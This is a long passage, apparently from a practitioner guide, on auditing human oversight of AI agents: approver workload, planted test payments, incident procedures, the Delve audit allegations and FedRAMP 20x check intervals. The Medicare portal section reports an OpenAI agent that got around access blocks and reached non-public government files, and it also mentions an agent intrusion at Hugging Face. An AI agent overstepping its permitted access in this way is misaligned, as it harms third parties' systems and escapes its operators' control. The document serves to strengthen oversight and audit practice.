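A script can find signs that human review isn't working, though it can't tell what an approver was thinking. It should first check whether she saw the requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 damage reports involved automatic approval. The script can look for settings that skip prompts or approve requests automatically, and compare the number of payments with the number of requests shown.

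#### Time per decision

Suppose one employee approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks and does nothing else, she has 72 seconds for each. If she has only two hours for approvals, she has 18 seconds for each. Suppose also that the procedure tells her to open the invoice, compare the bank details with the supplier's file and confirm that the goods arrived, which takes five minutes. The 400 payments would take about 33 hours, so she can't be following the procedure for all of them, even if the log records her approval of each one.

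Time is less useful as proof that a review was good. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. When they fixed the fault, they also spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But a pause in typing can also mean that the approver has left her desk. Eye movements and heart rate, which the researchers also recorded, didn't reliably separate good reviews from bad ones.

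A quick decision can also be sensible. The people in Yan's study who reviewed each action averaged about eight seconds per decision and still blocked more than half of the actions that went too far. The auditor should use timings to choose which approvals to ask about, such as a run of 50 payments approved two seconds apart.

#### Refusal rate

If an approver has never refused anything in 20,000 requests, the auditor should find out why. But a higher refusal rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose four of each day's 400 payments are bad. An employee who refuses only those four has a refusal rate of 1 per cent. One who refuses 12 at random has a rate of 3 per cent, but on nearly nine days in ten she catches none of the bad ones. Somebody has to know which payments were bad to tell the two employees apart.

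#### Planted requests

The auditor can test whether human approval is real by planting bad requests among the real ones and counting how many the approvers refuse. She needs the firm's permission, and the payment system must block the planted payments even if approved. The approvers shouldn't know when the test will happen. She should spread the requests across shifts and times of day, since Anthropic's testers did worse as their sessions went on.

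The planted requests should vary in difficulty. An approver who is looking at the screen should notice a payment of €900,000 to an unknown company, but would have to compare the details to notice one changed digit in a familiar supplier's account number. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a list of an agent's steps, so a test with only obvious errors would probably make the approvers look better than they are. As in the test with forged invoices, the auditor should also include genuine payments, some of them unusual.

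If the approvers refuse 24 of 30 planted requests, the catch rate is 80 per cent, but with so few requests the true rate could plausibly be from about 60 to 90 per cent. A refusal also doesn't prove that the approver noticed the planted problem. An approver may have refused a request with a changed account number because the amount looked odd, so the auditor should ask for the reason soon after the refusal.

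A test can briefly change the behaviour it measures. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that approvers who have just learned of a planted request may be unusually alert for a short time. The auditor should withhold the results until the round is over, and should not assume that a good score soon after approvers learn of a test will last.

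### What to find out from the approvers

The measurements show the auditor where to look, but she has to watch the approvers and talk to them to find out what is going wrong. She should sit with them during a busy period and a quiet one, and note whether they open the invoice or only read the agent's summary. She can then pick a payment they approved that morning and ask them what it was for, what they checked and what would have made them refuse it.

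It's best to interview approvers without their managers present. A manager may sincerely say that anyone can refuse a payment, while an approver remembers being told off for holding one up. The auditor can check both accounts against records of past refusals. Approvers have little authority to refuse if a manager overrode most refusals within minutes, or if they have a target for payments processed per hour. They also need options when they are unsure, such as asking for more information or pausing the agent.

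Even a conscientious approver can have too much work to review everything properly. One of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that with three hours to deliver something, he wasn't going to read any of it. The workload can also grow without anyone deciding to increase it. Carlucci and colleagues question whether human reviewers at AI companies can keep up with the number of changes their coding agents make. The auditor can ask how many payments the firm expected when it set up the approval step, how many there are now, and whether it has added staff.

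A training certificate shows only that someone attended a course. To find out whether the training worked, the auditor can ask approvers how this agent tends to go wrong, which is close to what Article 14 expects them to understand. If they can't name any of its typical mistakes, they are unlikely to know what to look for.

Some firms add a second approver for large payments, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests doing the same for consequential actions. This helps most if the two people work separately, because a second approver who can see that the first has approved may assume that the first did the checking.

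### Approving actions one at a time or in batches

If 400 requests a day are too many, the firm can let a person approve payments in batches. Zhao prefers this to confirming every action in the agent's interface, because approving each one may encourage automation bias. A batch can still be checked as strictly as a single payment if the grant lists every payee, amount and invoice and then expires. A script can confirm that each payment was on the list and that the agent made it only once.

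But batching doesn't give the employee more time. If she approves 20 batches of 20 payments, she has 24 minutes for each batch, which is still 72 seconds per payment. Batching helps only if seeing the payments together makes them easier to judge. For example, two invoices for the same delivery are much easier to notice side by side than three hours apart. Batching also means that one careless click releases 20 payments.

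The evidence on whether it works better to approve plans or individual actions is indirect. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may think harder about plans, but they may also reject many because they want the work done differently, which has little to do with safety. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut task time by 13.54 per cent compared with confirming only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. This is an argument against batching so many actions that the approver sees nothing until the work is finished.

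Broad standing permissions worked less well in another part of Yan's experiment, where 35 participants set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for whole categories, such as spending money or deleting things. They blocked only about 40 per cent of excessive actions, compared with 59.6 per cent for people who were asked about every action. Most of the difference came from approvals during the day. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned the later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. The rules also named no payee or amount, so the result is weak evidence about a batch that lists every payment.

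For the payment agent, the approver could reasonably approve routine payments to known suppliers in batches, with a limit on the total, and decide separately on new suppliers, changed bank details and unusually large amounts. A script can sort the payments this way, and the auditor can plant a changed account number in a routine batch to see whether the script or the approver catches it.

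## Auditing procedures through documents, interviews and observation

People may approve an agent's payments hundreds of times a day, which gives an auditor many decisions to measure. Other human controls are used rarely. In a year, the firm might consider reporting three incidents to outsiders, have a director accept one risk, and never stop the agent. With so few cases, the auditor has to understand each one in detail.

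| Control | A case to trace | Whom to interview | What to watch or repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response and notification | An incident found in customer complaints, not in the manager's file | On-call staff, the manager, the outsider who should have heard | A drill that ends with a notice ready to send |
| Assigned responsibility | A decision made while the usual person was away | The named person, the deputy, the people who report to them | A call to the deputy at night |
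| Risk acceptance | An acceptance that someone renewed after the agent had changed | The person who signed, the engineer who described the risk | A second qualified person's decision from the same papers |
| Change approval | A change now in use, traced back to its approval | The person who asked for it, the reviewer | A fresh review of the same change |
| Supplier checks | A supplier the firm accepted despite a weak report | The buyer, the security reviewer | The same check, from the original documents |
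| Staff reporting channel | One report, from arrival to reply | Whoever runs the channel, staff who have never used it | A test report |
| Decision to stop a deployment | An occasion when someone proposed stopping, whatever happened next | The person who proposed it, the person who decided | A rehearsal in which stopping costs the firm money |

The auditor starts with the written procedure, which describes what should happen. She then follows a real case, interviews people about it, rehearses the parts that look weak and repeats some of the work herself.

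### Reading the procedure

For each step, the procedure should specify who acts, by when, what record they leave and who takes over if they are away. A rule such as "Incidents are escalated promptly and affected parties informed where appropriate" omits all of this, so an auditor could not show that any case violated it.

Deadlines need particular care because their strictness depends on which event starts the clock. If the firm promises to tell customers within 72 hours of *confirming* an incident, its staff can spend three weeks confirming one and still be on time. Starting the clock at the first report leaves less room for delay.

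The incident procedure also has to cover intrusions by the firm's own agent. Most incident procedures assume that somebody has attacked the firm's laptop or database. An agent can instead gain unauthorized access to someone else's system, and the firm's contact list may then be useless because it covers only the firm's own customers and suppliers.

Some firms buy their procedures as templates. An auditor can quickly check for this by picking two or three things the document mentions, such as a weekly review meeting or a particular monitoring tool, and asking to see them.

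A risk acceptance is shorter, but it should still describe the possible harm in plain words, name someone with authority over the budget or the product, and give an expiry date. It should also list the changes that would require a new decision. Without that list, a director who accepted the risk of an agent that drafts emails may find a year later that her approval also covers an agent that sends them.

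### Following one case from start to finish

The auditor should choose the case herself, preferably from a source that the responsible team doesn't control. She might, for example, find this one in the customer service desk's call records. On Monday, a supplier phones to say that the firm's agent has emailed it another supplier's bank details, and a clerk opens a ticket. On Thursday, an engineer reads the ticket and labels it an incident. On Friday, the manager decides to tell the supplier whose details leaked. The firm emails that supplier the following Tuesday.

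The firm's dashboard shows that the manager decided within 24 hours, which is true if the clock starts on Thursday, but the affected supplier waited eight days. A script could have calculated either figure, but someone had to find the phone call that started the supplier's wait before the script could calculate the longer one.

The auditor then checks whether, after the notice, the engineers fixed the fault, whether the fix works, and whether anyone looked for other suppliers with the same problem. For incidents that the manager decided not to report, she checks when the reasons were written, because reasons first recorded a week before the audit are weak evidence of what the manager was thinking at the time of the decision.

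An auditor can best trace changes backwards, starting with a setting that is in use now and looking for its approval, because a change that skipped the process won't appear in the list of approvals. To check decisions about stopping a deployment, she looks for meetings and messages in which someone proposed stopping, because firms usually keep a record of the launches they delayed but are less likely to keep one of the objections they overruled.

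### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a public website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI was using the agent to research public spending on medicine, and that the agent got around the blocks it met. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australian ministers described the impact as minor.

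The slow response is what matters for a procedural audit. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Services Australia is the government agency that runs the portal.

| Period (Australian time) | Length | What happened | Control involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | The agent broke in; OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by the end of this period | Detection |
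| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew, but had not told the agency | Notification |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unnoticed in an inbox for tip-offs from the public | Choice of contact |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | The agency confirmed the weakness, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline | Containment |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | News of the incident reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute | Escalation |

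Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date in the United States. The split between the first two periods is also approximate, because OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but someone there may have known earlier.

An auditor with complete logs of the agent's actions could have found the break-in and perhaps listed the files the agent read, but the logs would not have shown that people at OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least four weeks before they told the agency. To establish that, she would need the security team's case file and the company's outgoing mail. She would have to interview those people to find out why they waited.

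OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. He said the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

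The reason is plausible, since OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of runs and would not have wanted to send false alarms. But Kwon agreed that the victim might not have discovered the break-in without the email, and while OpenAI checked its facts, anyone else who found the weakness in the portal could have exploited it.

On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", and that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of them "as soon as possible". An auditor can't test compliance with that phrase because it sets no deadline. The framework's timetable also concerns publication, so she would need to ask for a separate deadline for telling the victim privately.

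The choice of contact is a smaller failure but an easy one to repeat. The minister responsible said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A sender can avoid relying on how often someone reads an inbox by asking for an acknowledgement and phoning if none arrives by the next morning.

Accounts of the incident also changed over time. Early on, Australia's deputy prime minister said the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared entirely normal, with only public information accessed. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites. Accounts can change without anyone lying, because investigations turn up new facts. The auditor should therefore record the date of every statement she relies on and recheck the early ones.

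### Interviewing people separately

Kwon's explanation is one senior person's account, given after the event. An auditor at OpenAI would also want to ask the people who wrote the August record whether any of them suggested telling the agency immediately. If someone did, the auditor would need to find out who decided to wait and whether that person knew the weakness was still open. An executive may not know the answers.

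It is usually best to interview the people who do the work before their managers. The auditor can then ask the managers about specific events instead of hearing a general description of the procedure. She should interview people separately, since a junior engineer is unlikely to contradict the head of security in a joint interview.

Questions about the last real case work better than questions about the rules. People can answer "What do you do when there is an incident?" by reciting the written procedure. "Tell me about the last incident. How did you hear of it?" is harder to answer from a template, and the auditor can check the reply against the ticket, the phone record or the rota.

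Interviewees' accounts will differ, but most of the differences matter little, because people forget dates and remember their own part best. Differences over who had the power to act matter more. If the manager says her deputy covers for her, the deputy says he would wait for her to call back, and the on-call engineer can't name the deputy, then the firm effectively has no deputy.

If nobody has used a staff reporting channel all year, there may have been nothing to report, or staff may not trust it. The auditor can ask staff whether they know how to use the channel, who they think reads the messages and what happened to the last person who complained. She can also arrange with one senior person to send a test report about the agent's team and see who receives it. The test could show that the head of that team is on the mailing list, which she might not learn from the policy.

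The auditor has to protect the identities of the people she interviews. In a team of three, even an unnamed quotation can reveal who said it, so she may have to leave out the most useful one and look for a record that shows the same thing.

### Watching and rehearsing

An auditor can watch some procedures as they happen. For example, she can sit in on the weekly meeting that approves changes and note how long each change is discussed, who speaks and whether anyone has opened the test results. People tend to behave better when someone is watching, so a careless meeting is stronger evidence about usual practice than a careful one.

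Procedures that are rarely used need to be rehearsed. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through what they would do. This is cheap and finds gaps in the plan, but everyone is awake, in the room and expecting a problem. A live drill, in which a false alert arrives without warning at two in the morning, also tests whether staff can be reached by phone.

For the payment agent, the auditor could run the drill in a week when the manager is on leave. She plants an alert that the agent has logged in to a supplier's system, then records when each person learns of it, when someone revokes the agent's access and when a notice to the supplier is ready. She should supply only some of the facts, to test whether staff will draft a notice without the rest. If they wait until they know everything, they are likely to repeat the delay over the Medicare portal.

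A drill can't reproduce the embarrassment of telling a real customer, or the cost of stopping an agent that earns money. The auditor can add some of this pressure by having a sales director argue against stopping, with real figures. Even so, a team that stops a pretend agent in ten minutes has shown mainly that it knows how. Past decisions, if there are any, are better evidence of whether it would be willing to stop a real one.

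### Repeating the work, and choosing how many cases to check

The auditor can also redo a piece of work and compare results. For example, a firm's file on a supplier may contain the entry "security report reviewed, no issues". The auditor reads the same report and finds that it excludes the service the agent uses. She could not have learned this from the firm's records, because the reviewer had filled in the form correctly.

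Repeating a judgement takes more care. The auditor gives a second qualified person the papers the director had when accepting a risk. She withholds the decision and anything that happened afterwards, because hindsight makes most risks look obvious. If the reviewer disagrees with the director, the director isn't necessarily wrong. But if the reviewer can't tell from the papers what the risk was, the director probably couldn't either.

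For controls that operate often, the auditor can check a random sample. Suppose the firm made 600 changes to its agents last year, and each should have had a second reviewer. If she picks 59 at random and finds a second review for every one, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 5 per cent of the changes lacked one, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. More than 20 of the 600 changes could still have lacked a second review.

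If she finds one deviation among the 59, the upper limit rises to about 8 per cent. She can't keep drawing cases until the result looks better, because the 95 per cent confidence level would no longer hold. She should find out why that change went through without a review, since the same cause may have let others through.

The auditor should draw the sample from the records of the system that installs changes, not from the list of approvals. Even then, the sample shows only that a second person signed. To judge the quality of the reviews, she might repeat ten of the 59. Since there were only three incidents in the year, she should read all of them instead of sampling.

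Auditors can sometimes use dates alone to check how promptly an organisation acted in every case. Australia's federal auditor did this for Services Australia, the agency that OpenAI was so slow to tell. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, including 117 (71 per cent) that it reported at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. The auditor didn't need interviews to establish these delays, but explaining them may require more than dates.

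According to the same audit, an internal audit in September 2023 found that Services Australia was not assessing breaches within the 30 days the law allows, and recommended a central register. The agency reported the recommendations closed the following month, but the federal audit office had not verified that anyone had carried them out. A "closed" entry in a tracking system is a claim by the audited party, so the auditor should ask to see the register.

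### What outside reviewers of AI developers could see

Few outsiders have examined an AI developer's procedures from the inside, and what they could conclude depended heavily on their access.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion went further than most because the investigators worked in OpenAI's offices and interviewed its researchers. They could describe in detail what the agents did, but the limits in their agreement with OpenAI prevented them from judging whether the company's incident procedure worked. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR mainly assessed the company's written argument.

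Carlucci and colleagues had only public material, so they could show that a role was missing from the published frameworks but not that it was missing from the companies.

The Australian parliament had leverage that researchers lack. It obtained government messages and questioned an OpenAI executive in public. But the messages mostly show how the government handled OpenAI's notice, and contain little about what OpenAI did in the 29 days before sending it.

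Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for giving auditors much deeper access, with secure access to non-public information. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification meant to hold up even against a developer that tries to deceive the auditor. This is a design for future audits, so it can't yet show how much more auditors would find with such access.

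The proposal at least makes reviews easier to compare. A report that a company "underwent external review" could mean that reviewers spent six days in its offices or an afternoon reading a PDF. Readers should ask which documents the reviewers chose for themselves, whom they interviewed without a manager present, and what the agreement kept them from examining.

### The allegations against Delve

Access to evidence doesn't help auditors if the evidence was invented for the audit. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing security audits, of inventing evidence. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the company had reached a $300 million valuation.

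The dispute is mainly about SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. A Type II report covers how the controls operated over a period of time. The disputed reports aren't specific to AI agents, but they rely on the same kinds of documents as the human part of an agent audit, including risk assessments, training records and meeting minutes.

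In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for a former customer and to have analysed hundreds of leaked draft reports. The table separates the main allegations, Delve's reply and what the company has confirmed.

| Question | Allegation | Delve's reply | What Delve has confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the auditors' conclusions? | Delve generated them before any auditor saw the evidence | Independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | It has halted automation that interacts with audit workflows |
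| Did Delve invent evidence? | It supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened, and marked checks as passed for employees who had done nothing | It supplied templates, which customers had to review and edit | It provides templates for minutes, policies and risk assessments |
| Were the auditors independent? | Nearly all recent customers used one of two firms that approved reports without real checks | Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network of accredited firms | It is removing firms that don't meet its standards |

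The replies come from Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* and from a later statement by its chief executive, Kaushik, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik says that the company grew quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He believes that an attacker bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign. Even if he is right, the documents could still be genuine, so his account doesn't answer the allegations about their contents.

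#### How strong the textual evidence is

DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and found the same sentence about endpoint security in 493 of them. This proves little by itself. Delve points out that many customers adopt the same standard set of controls, so their reports are bound to share wording.

The conclusions are harder to explain. All 259 Type II drafts reportedly state that incident response could not be tested because "there no security incidents", with the same missing verb. They also all state that there had been no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities. If each company independently had only a 5 per cent chance of such a change during the period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than two in a million.

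So the sentence was almost certainly standard text. The leaked files were drafts, though, so an auditor may have checked it later. According to Delve, customers receive a draft report to edit, and licensed auditors then test the controls before issuing the final version. The drafts are sloppy but harmless if auditors replaced the standard conclusions with their own, but if auditors signed them unchanged, the reports claimed tests that nobody had done. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show which happened.

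IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a further allegation that conclusions existed before the observation periods ended. Timestamps could test this one fairly directly.

#### What has been established

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. One of the founders described this as "parting ways". The removal doesn't show that the allegations are true.

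In May 2026 a law firm's article, Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, still described the situation as unfolding. According to Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, has said it will act against members if auditors turn out to have broken professional standards or worked without a licence. None of these is a finding of fraud by a court, a regulator or a professional body.

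Delve has offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. It has also promised customers direct contact with their auditors. The repeat audits could produce useful evidence if someone published how often they agreed with the original audits.

#### How an auditor could catch invented evidence

A script that checks whether a firm has board minutes, a risk assessment and training records would pass all the documents DeepDelver describes. An auditor who only reads them might pass them too, because a well-written template looks much like a genuine document.

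The auditor has a better chance of finding out whether the documents are accurate if she checks them against other evidence. She can ask two directors separately what the board discussed in March, and check their calendars for the meeting. She can ask an employee what the training covered. If the risk assessment lists ten risks, she can ask the engineers which one worries them most and whether any are missing. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns that a risk assessment that fails to address issues such as configuration changes and the reliability of outputs can create a false sense that controls are effective. A list copied from another company is likely to have such gaps.

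A customer who receives one report can't see that 258 others match it, but she can still question whether its findings are believable. Mondaq suggests asking who performed the audit, what it left out, when the testing took place and whether "zero incidents" makes sense. She could also ask the audit firm for its engagement letter and the name of the person who tested a particular control.

### Who checks the auditor

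Accounting firms in the AICPA's peer review programme have another firm review their work once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). These reviews are a real check, but they are infrequent. Lema AI, which sells software for assessing suppliers, points out that a new firm can market its reports before its first review. A buyer should therefore ask whether the firm is enrolled, and for the date and result of its last review.

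Closer inspection finds failures even among established auditors. The US board that inspects audits of public companies looks for cases in which a firm lacked enough appropriate evidence for its opinion. Journal of Accountancy reports that the board found significantly fewer such cases in its 2025 inspections than in 2024. These inspections cover audits of financial statements, and nothing comparable is yet available for audits of AI agents.

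An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays it. The audited party usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may lose the client by reporting too many problems. The risk grows if one software supplier brings the auditor most of its work, because that supplier can send future clients elsewhere. The buyer can ask what share of the auditor's income comes through one supplier and how many audits ended without a clean report. DeepDelver says Delve told customers that none of them had ever failed an audit. Such a claim should concern a buyer, whether or not Delve made it.

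#### AIUC's several roles

AIUC has more roles than an ordinary auditor. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and insures the agents, although outside firms review part of the evidence for a certificate.

AIUC has a conflict of interest. If it fails an agent, it may lose a customer for both the certificate and the insurance. If too many agents fail, it can relax the standard. It also has a commercial reason to present the standard as a good measure of risk, and it can do so without any outside body's agreement.

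*Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), an essay by AIUC's founders, presents the insurance as the remedy. It argues that insurers have a financial reason to measure and reduce risk because they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer that certifies dangerous agents should therefore lose money on them, whereas an ordinary certifier collects its fee whether or not the product later fails.

This argument is good for losses that the policy covers, but much weaker for the rest. A policy has a limit and exclusions, and a stranger whose data an agent leaks may never find out, let alone file a claim. Claims can also take years to arrive, while new certificates bring in income immediately. And if other insurers carry most of the risk, AIUC may lose little when an agent fails.

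A buyer can test the founders' argument by asking how much of each loss AIUC bears, how many agents it has refused to certify and whether an outside auditor can block a certificate. She can also ask whether premiums vary with test results. If the premium is the same for an agent that barely passed as for one that passed easily, the insurer is not relying much on its own tests.

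## Setting how often to check, and what schemes and laws require

Even a careful audit report goes out of date. If the firm gives its agent a new payment tool a week after the audit, much of the report may no longer apply. The firm therefore has to decide how often to repeat each check and which changes should trigger an early one.

### Choosing an interval

How often to check a control depends on how fast it can change, how much harm a failure does before anyone notices, and what a check costs. An engineer can change a credential lifetime in seconds, but approvers usually become careless over weeks or months.

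A simple model combines the three. Suppose a control fails λ times per day on average, each day of unnoticed failure costs h, and each check costs c. A failure that starts at a random moment lasts about half an interval before the next check finds it. Checking every T days therefore has an average daily cost of:

c/T + λhT/2

The cheapest interval is:

T = √(2c / λh)

The figures in this example are invented. A script that reads the credential lifetime costs €0.10 per run, including the time staff spend on false alarms. The setting goes wrong twice a year, and each day of failure costs €500, so the best interval between checks is about six and a half hours. Testing and interviewing the people who approve payments costs €1,500 each time. Their reviews become careless once every two years, and each day of careless review costs €200, so the best interval is about 105 days, or roughly once a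 quarter.

Nobody knows λ or h precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of estimation errors on the interval. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is only twice as long as it should be.

In the model, a check always finds the failure. If each check has only a 50% chance of finding it, the failure lasts one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval. The firm may then gain more by improving the check than by running it more often. Running it more often doesn't help with a failure that the check can never detect. For example, the script that compares the agent's permitted domains with the latest approved list will miss a gradual expansion whether it runs yearly or hourly.

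Some failures also begin and end between checks. When the engineer raised the credential lifetime for a week in March, a check every 30 days would have had about a 23 per cent chance of catching the change. A check every three days would have caught it, as would a monthly review of the setting's change history.

Periodic checks cannot prevent harm that happens all at once, however often they run. If the agent can send €1 million in a single payment, a nightly check finds the loss the next morning. The firm needs a limit that blocks the payment, and the nightly check can confirm that the limit is still in place.

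### Events that call for a fresh check

A fixed schedule works badly for controls that depend on something else staying the same, so the firm should also list the events that trigger a new check.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version from the supplier | Safety tests, including the accuracy of any automatic grader |
| A new tool or permission | Permissions against the task, isolation, spending limits, the risk acceptance |
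| Reworded instructions | The tests for whatever behaviour the instructions govern |
| A new hosting company or other supplier | The supplier check, network routes, the auditor's access to logs |
| A large rise in the number of actions | Approvers' workload, total spending, log storage |
| A named manager or approver leaves | Accounts, deputies, the contact list |
| An incident or a failed check | The control that failed, and others that could fail for the same reason |

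The deployment system can detect some of these events, such as a change in the hash of the instruction file, and start the tests itself. The personnel department has to report others. A supplier may change a hosted model without telling anyone, so the firm can run a small, fixed set of cases every week and compare the results, though this will reveal only large shifts.

Repeating every check after every minor change would waste a lot of time. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's security programme for cloud services, classes changes as routine recurring, adaptive or transformative. A firm could sort its own changes similarly. It might leave routine software patches to the nightly scripts, rerun the relevant tests when an existing tool changes, and ask the director to reconsider the risk when the agent gains a new power, such as making payments.

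The team that wants to release a change has a reason to call it routine, so the auditor should classify a sample of changes herself and compare her results with the team's. During the pilot of FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* (2025), providers had a reason to be honest because those that didn't properly track significant changes and report them to their assessors risked having to repeat the full initial assessment.

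### FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for US federal agencies. Its newer path, 20x, relies on Key Security Indicators, each of which describes a security outcome the provider has to demonstrate, such as restricted network traffic. FedRAMP doesn't certify that AI agents are safe, and an agent on a certified service could still pay a forged invoice. But 20x is a useful comparison because it sets separate intervals for machine and human checks.

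In June, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was no longer just a pilot and that its new consolidated rules would become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027. The FedRAMP (2026) site dates the first full 20x certification at Class C to 2 November 2026, so the scheme has almost no track record outside the pilots.

The pilot required machine checks every 7 days for services at the Low impact level and every 3 days for those at Moderate. The current rules replace impact levels with classes, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) keeps the 7-day interval for Class B and the 3-day interval for Class C.

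| Check under 20x | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of machine-based resources | Monthly (recommended) | Every 7 days | Every 3 days | Not yet set |
| Status of other resources | No set interval | Every 3 months | Every 3 months | Every 3 months |
| Search for weaknesses in resources likely to drift (recommended) | Every 3 months | Monthly | Every 14 days | Every 7 days |
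| Search for weaknesses in other resources (recommended) | Every 6 months | Every 6 months | Monthly | Monthly |

The first two rows cover whether things are as documented and work as intended. The last two cover the search for new weaknesses. In those rows, "drift" means a resource gradually departs from its intended state. These rules apply from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

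FedRAMP also recommends deadlines for acting on findings. At Class C, a provider should reduce the most serious kind of weakness within 2 days if attackers can probably exploit it and can reach it from the internet, or within 16 days if they probably can't exploit it. Shorter checking intervals help less when the deadline is long. If a fix takes 16 days, checking daily instead of every three days cuts the longest exposure only from 19 days to 17, before counting the time to evaluate the finding.

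A failure in the checking process also counts as a vulnerability. If a nightly script stopped running in May, that would be a finding even if the control it checks worked. An auditor of AI agents could adopt the same rule, because a script that has stopped raises no alarms and can easily be mistaken for one that has found no problems.

#### How much the provider has to automate

The second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, it required automated validation of at least 70 per cent of the indicators. FedRAMP's current certification rules (2026) instead set a number of automated methods for each indicator. A Class B provider should have at least one, a Class C provider must have two, and a Class D provider must have four.

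This closes a loophole in the 70 per cent threshold. With the 60 indicators FedRAMP had before cutting them to 46, a provider could have met the threshold by automating the 42 easiest. But a second method adds little if it has the same weakness as the first. For example, two scripts that read the same firewall settings will both miss a route that bypasses the firewall.

#### Who checks the checks

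Under the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, assessors had to examine the provider's checking process as well as its results. They had to look at the effectiveness, completeness and integrity of both automated and human processes, and whether those processes covered every resource on the provider's list. They could not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produced it.

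The current rules are more general. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine security measures at a technical level and establish that they match their documentation and have the intended effect. Providers in Classes B to D must have every indicator independently assessed at least once a year. FedRAMP's guidance for assessors says that 20x assessments examine the indicators "and their validation systems", so assessors are still expected to verify the checks themselves. The guidance also tells assessors to speak with the provider's engineers and then test what the engineers say.

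The auditor could add a forbidden tool to a test copy of an AI agent and see whether the nightly script raises an alarm. She could also compare the script's list of agents with the cloud bill, which may include an agent that nobody added to the list.

FedRAMP also tests people. Every quarter it sends providers an emergency test message, and they must complete the actions in it by a deadline. A firm that runs agents could test its own security inbox the same way, including at weekends, to check whether anyone reads it.

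Providers also have to report every three months. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires each report to list reportable incidents or attest that none occurred. Without the attestation, a report that listed no incidents could mean that nobody looked, and an auditor would have no claim to disprove.

#### What the pilot field study found

*Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes the first pilot from the perspective of someone who led submissions for several cloud products. The older FedRAMP process often required a security plan of 800 to 1,000 pages or more. In the pilot, Teuscher's team collected most of its evidence through software interfaces and automated processes, and submitted a machine-readable file instead of a long written account. The work took one or two full-time engineers.

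That small team used AI tools and could reuse evidence from earlier audits, advantages that another firm may lack. Some indicators still needed manual checks, although the programme's goal was to automate validation for more than 80 per cent of requirements.

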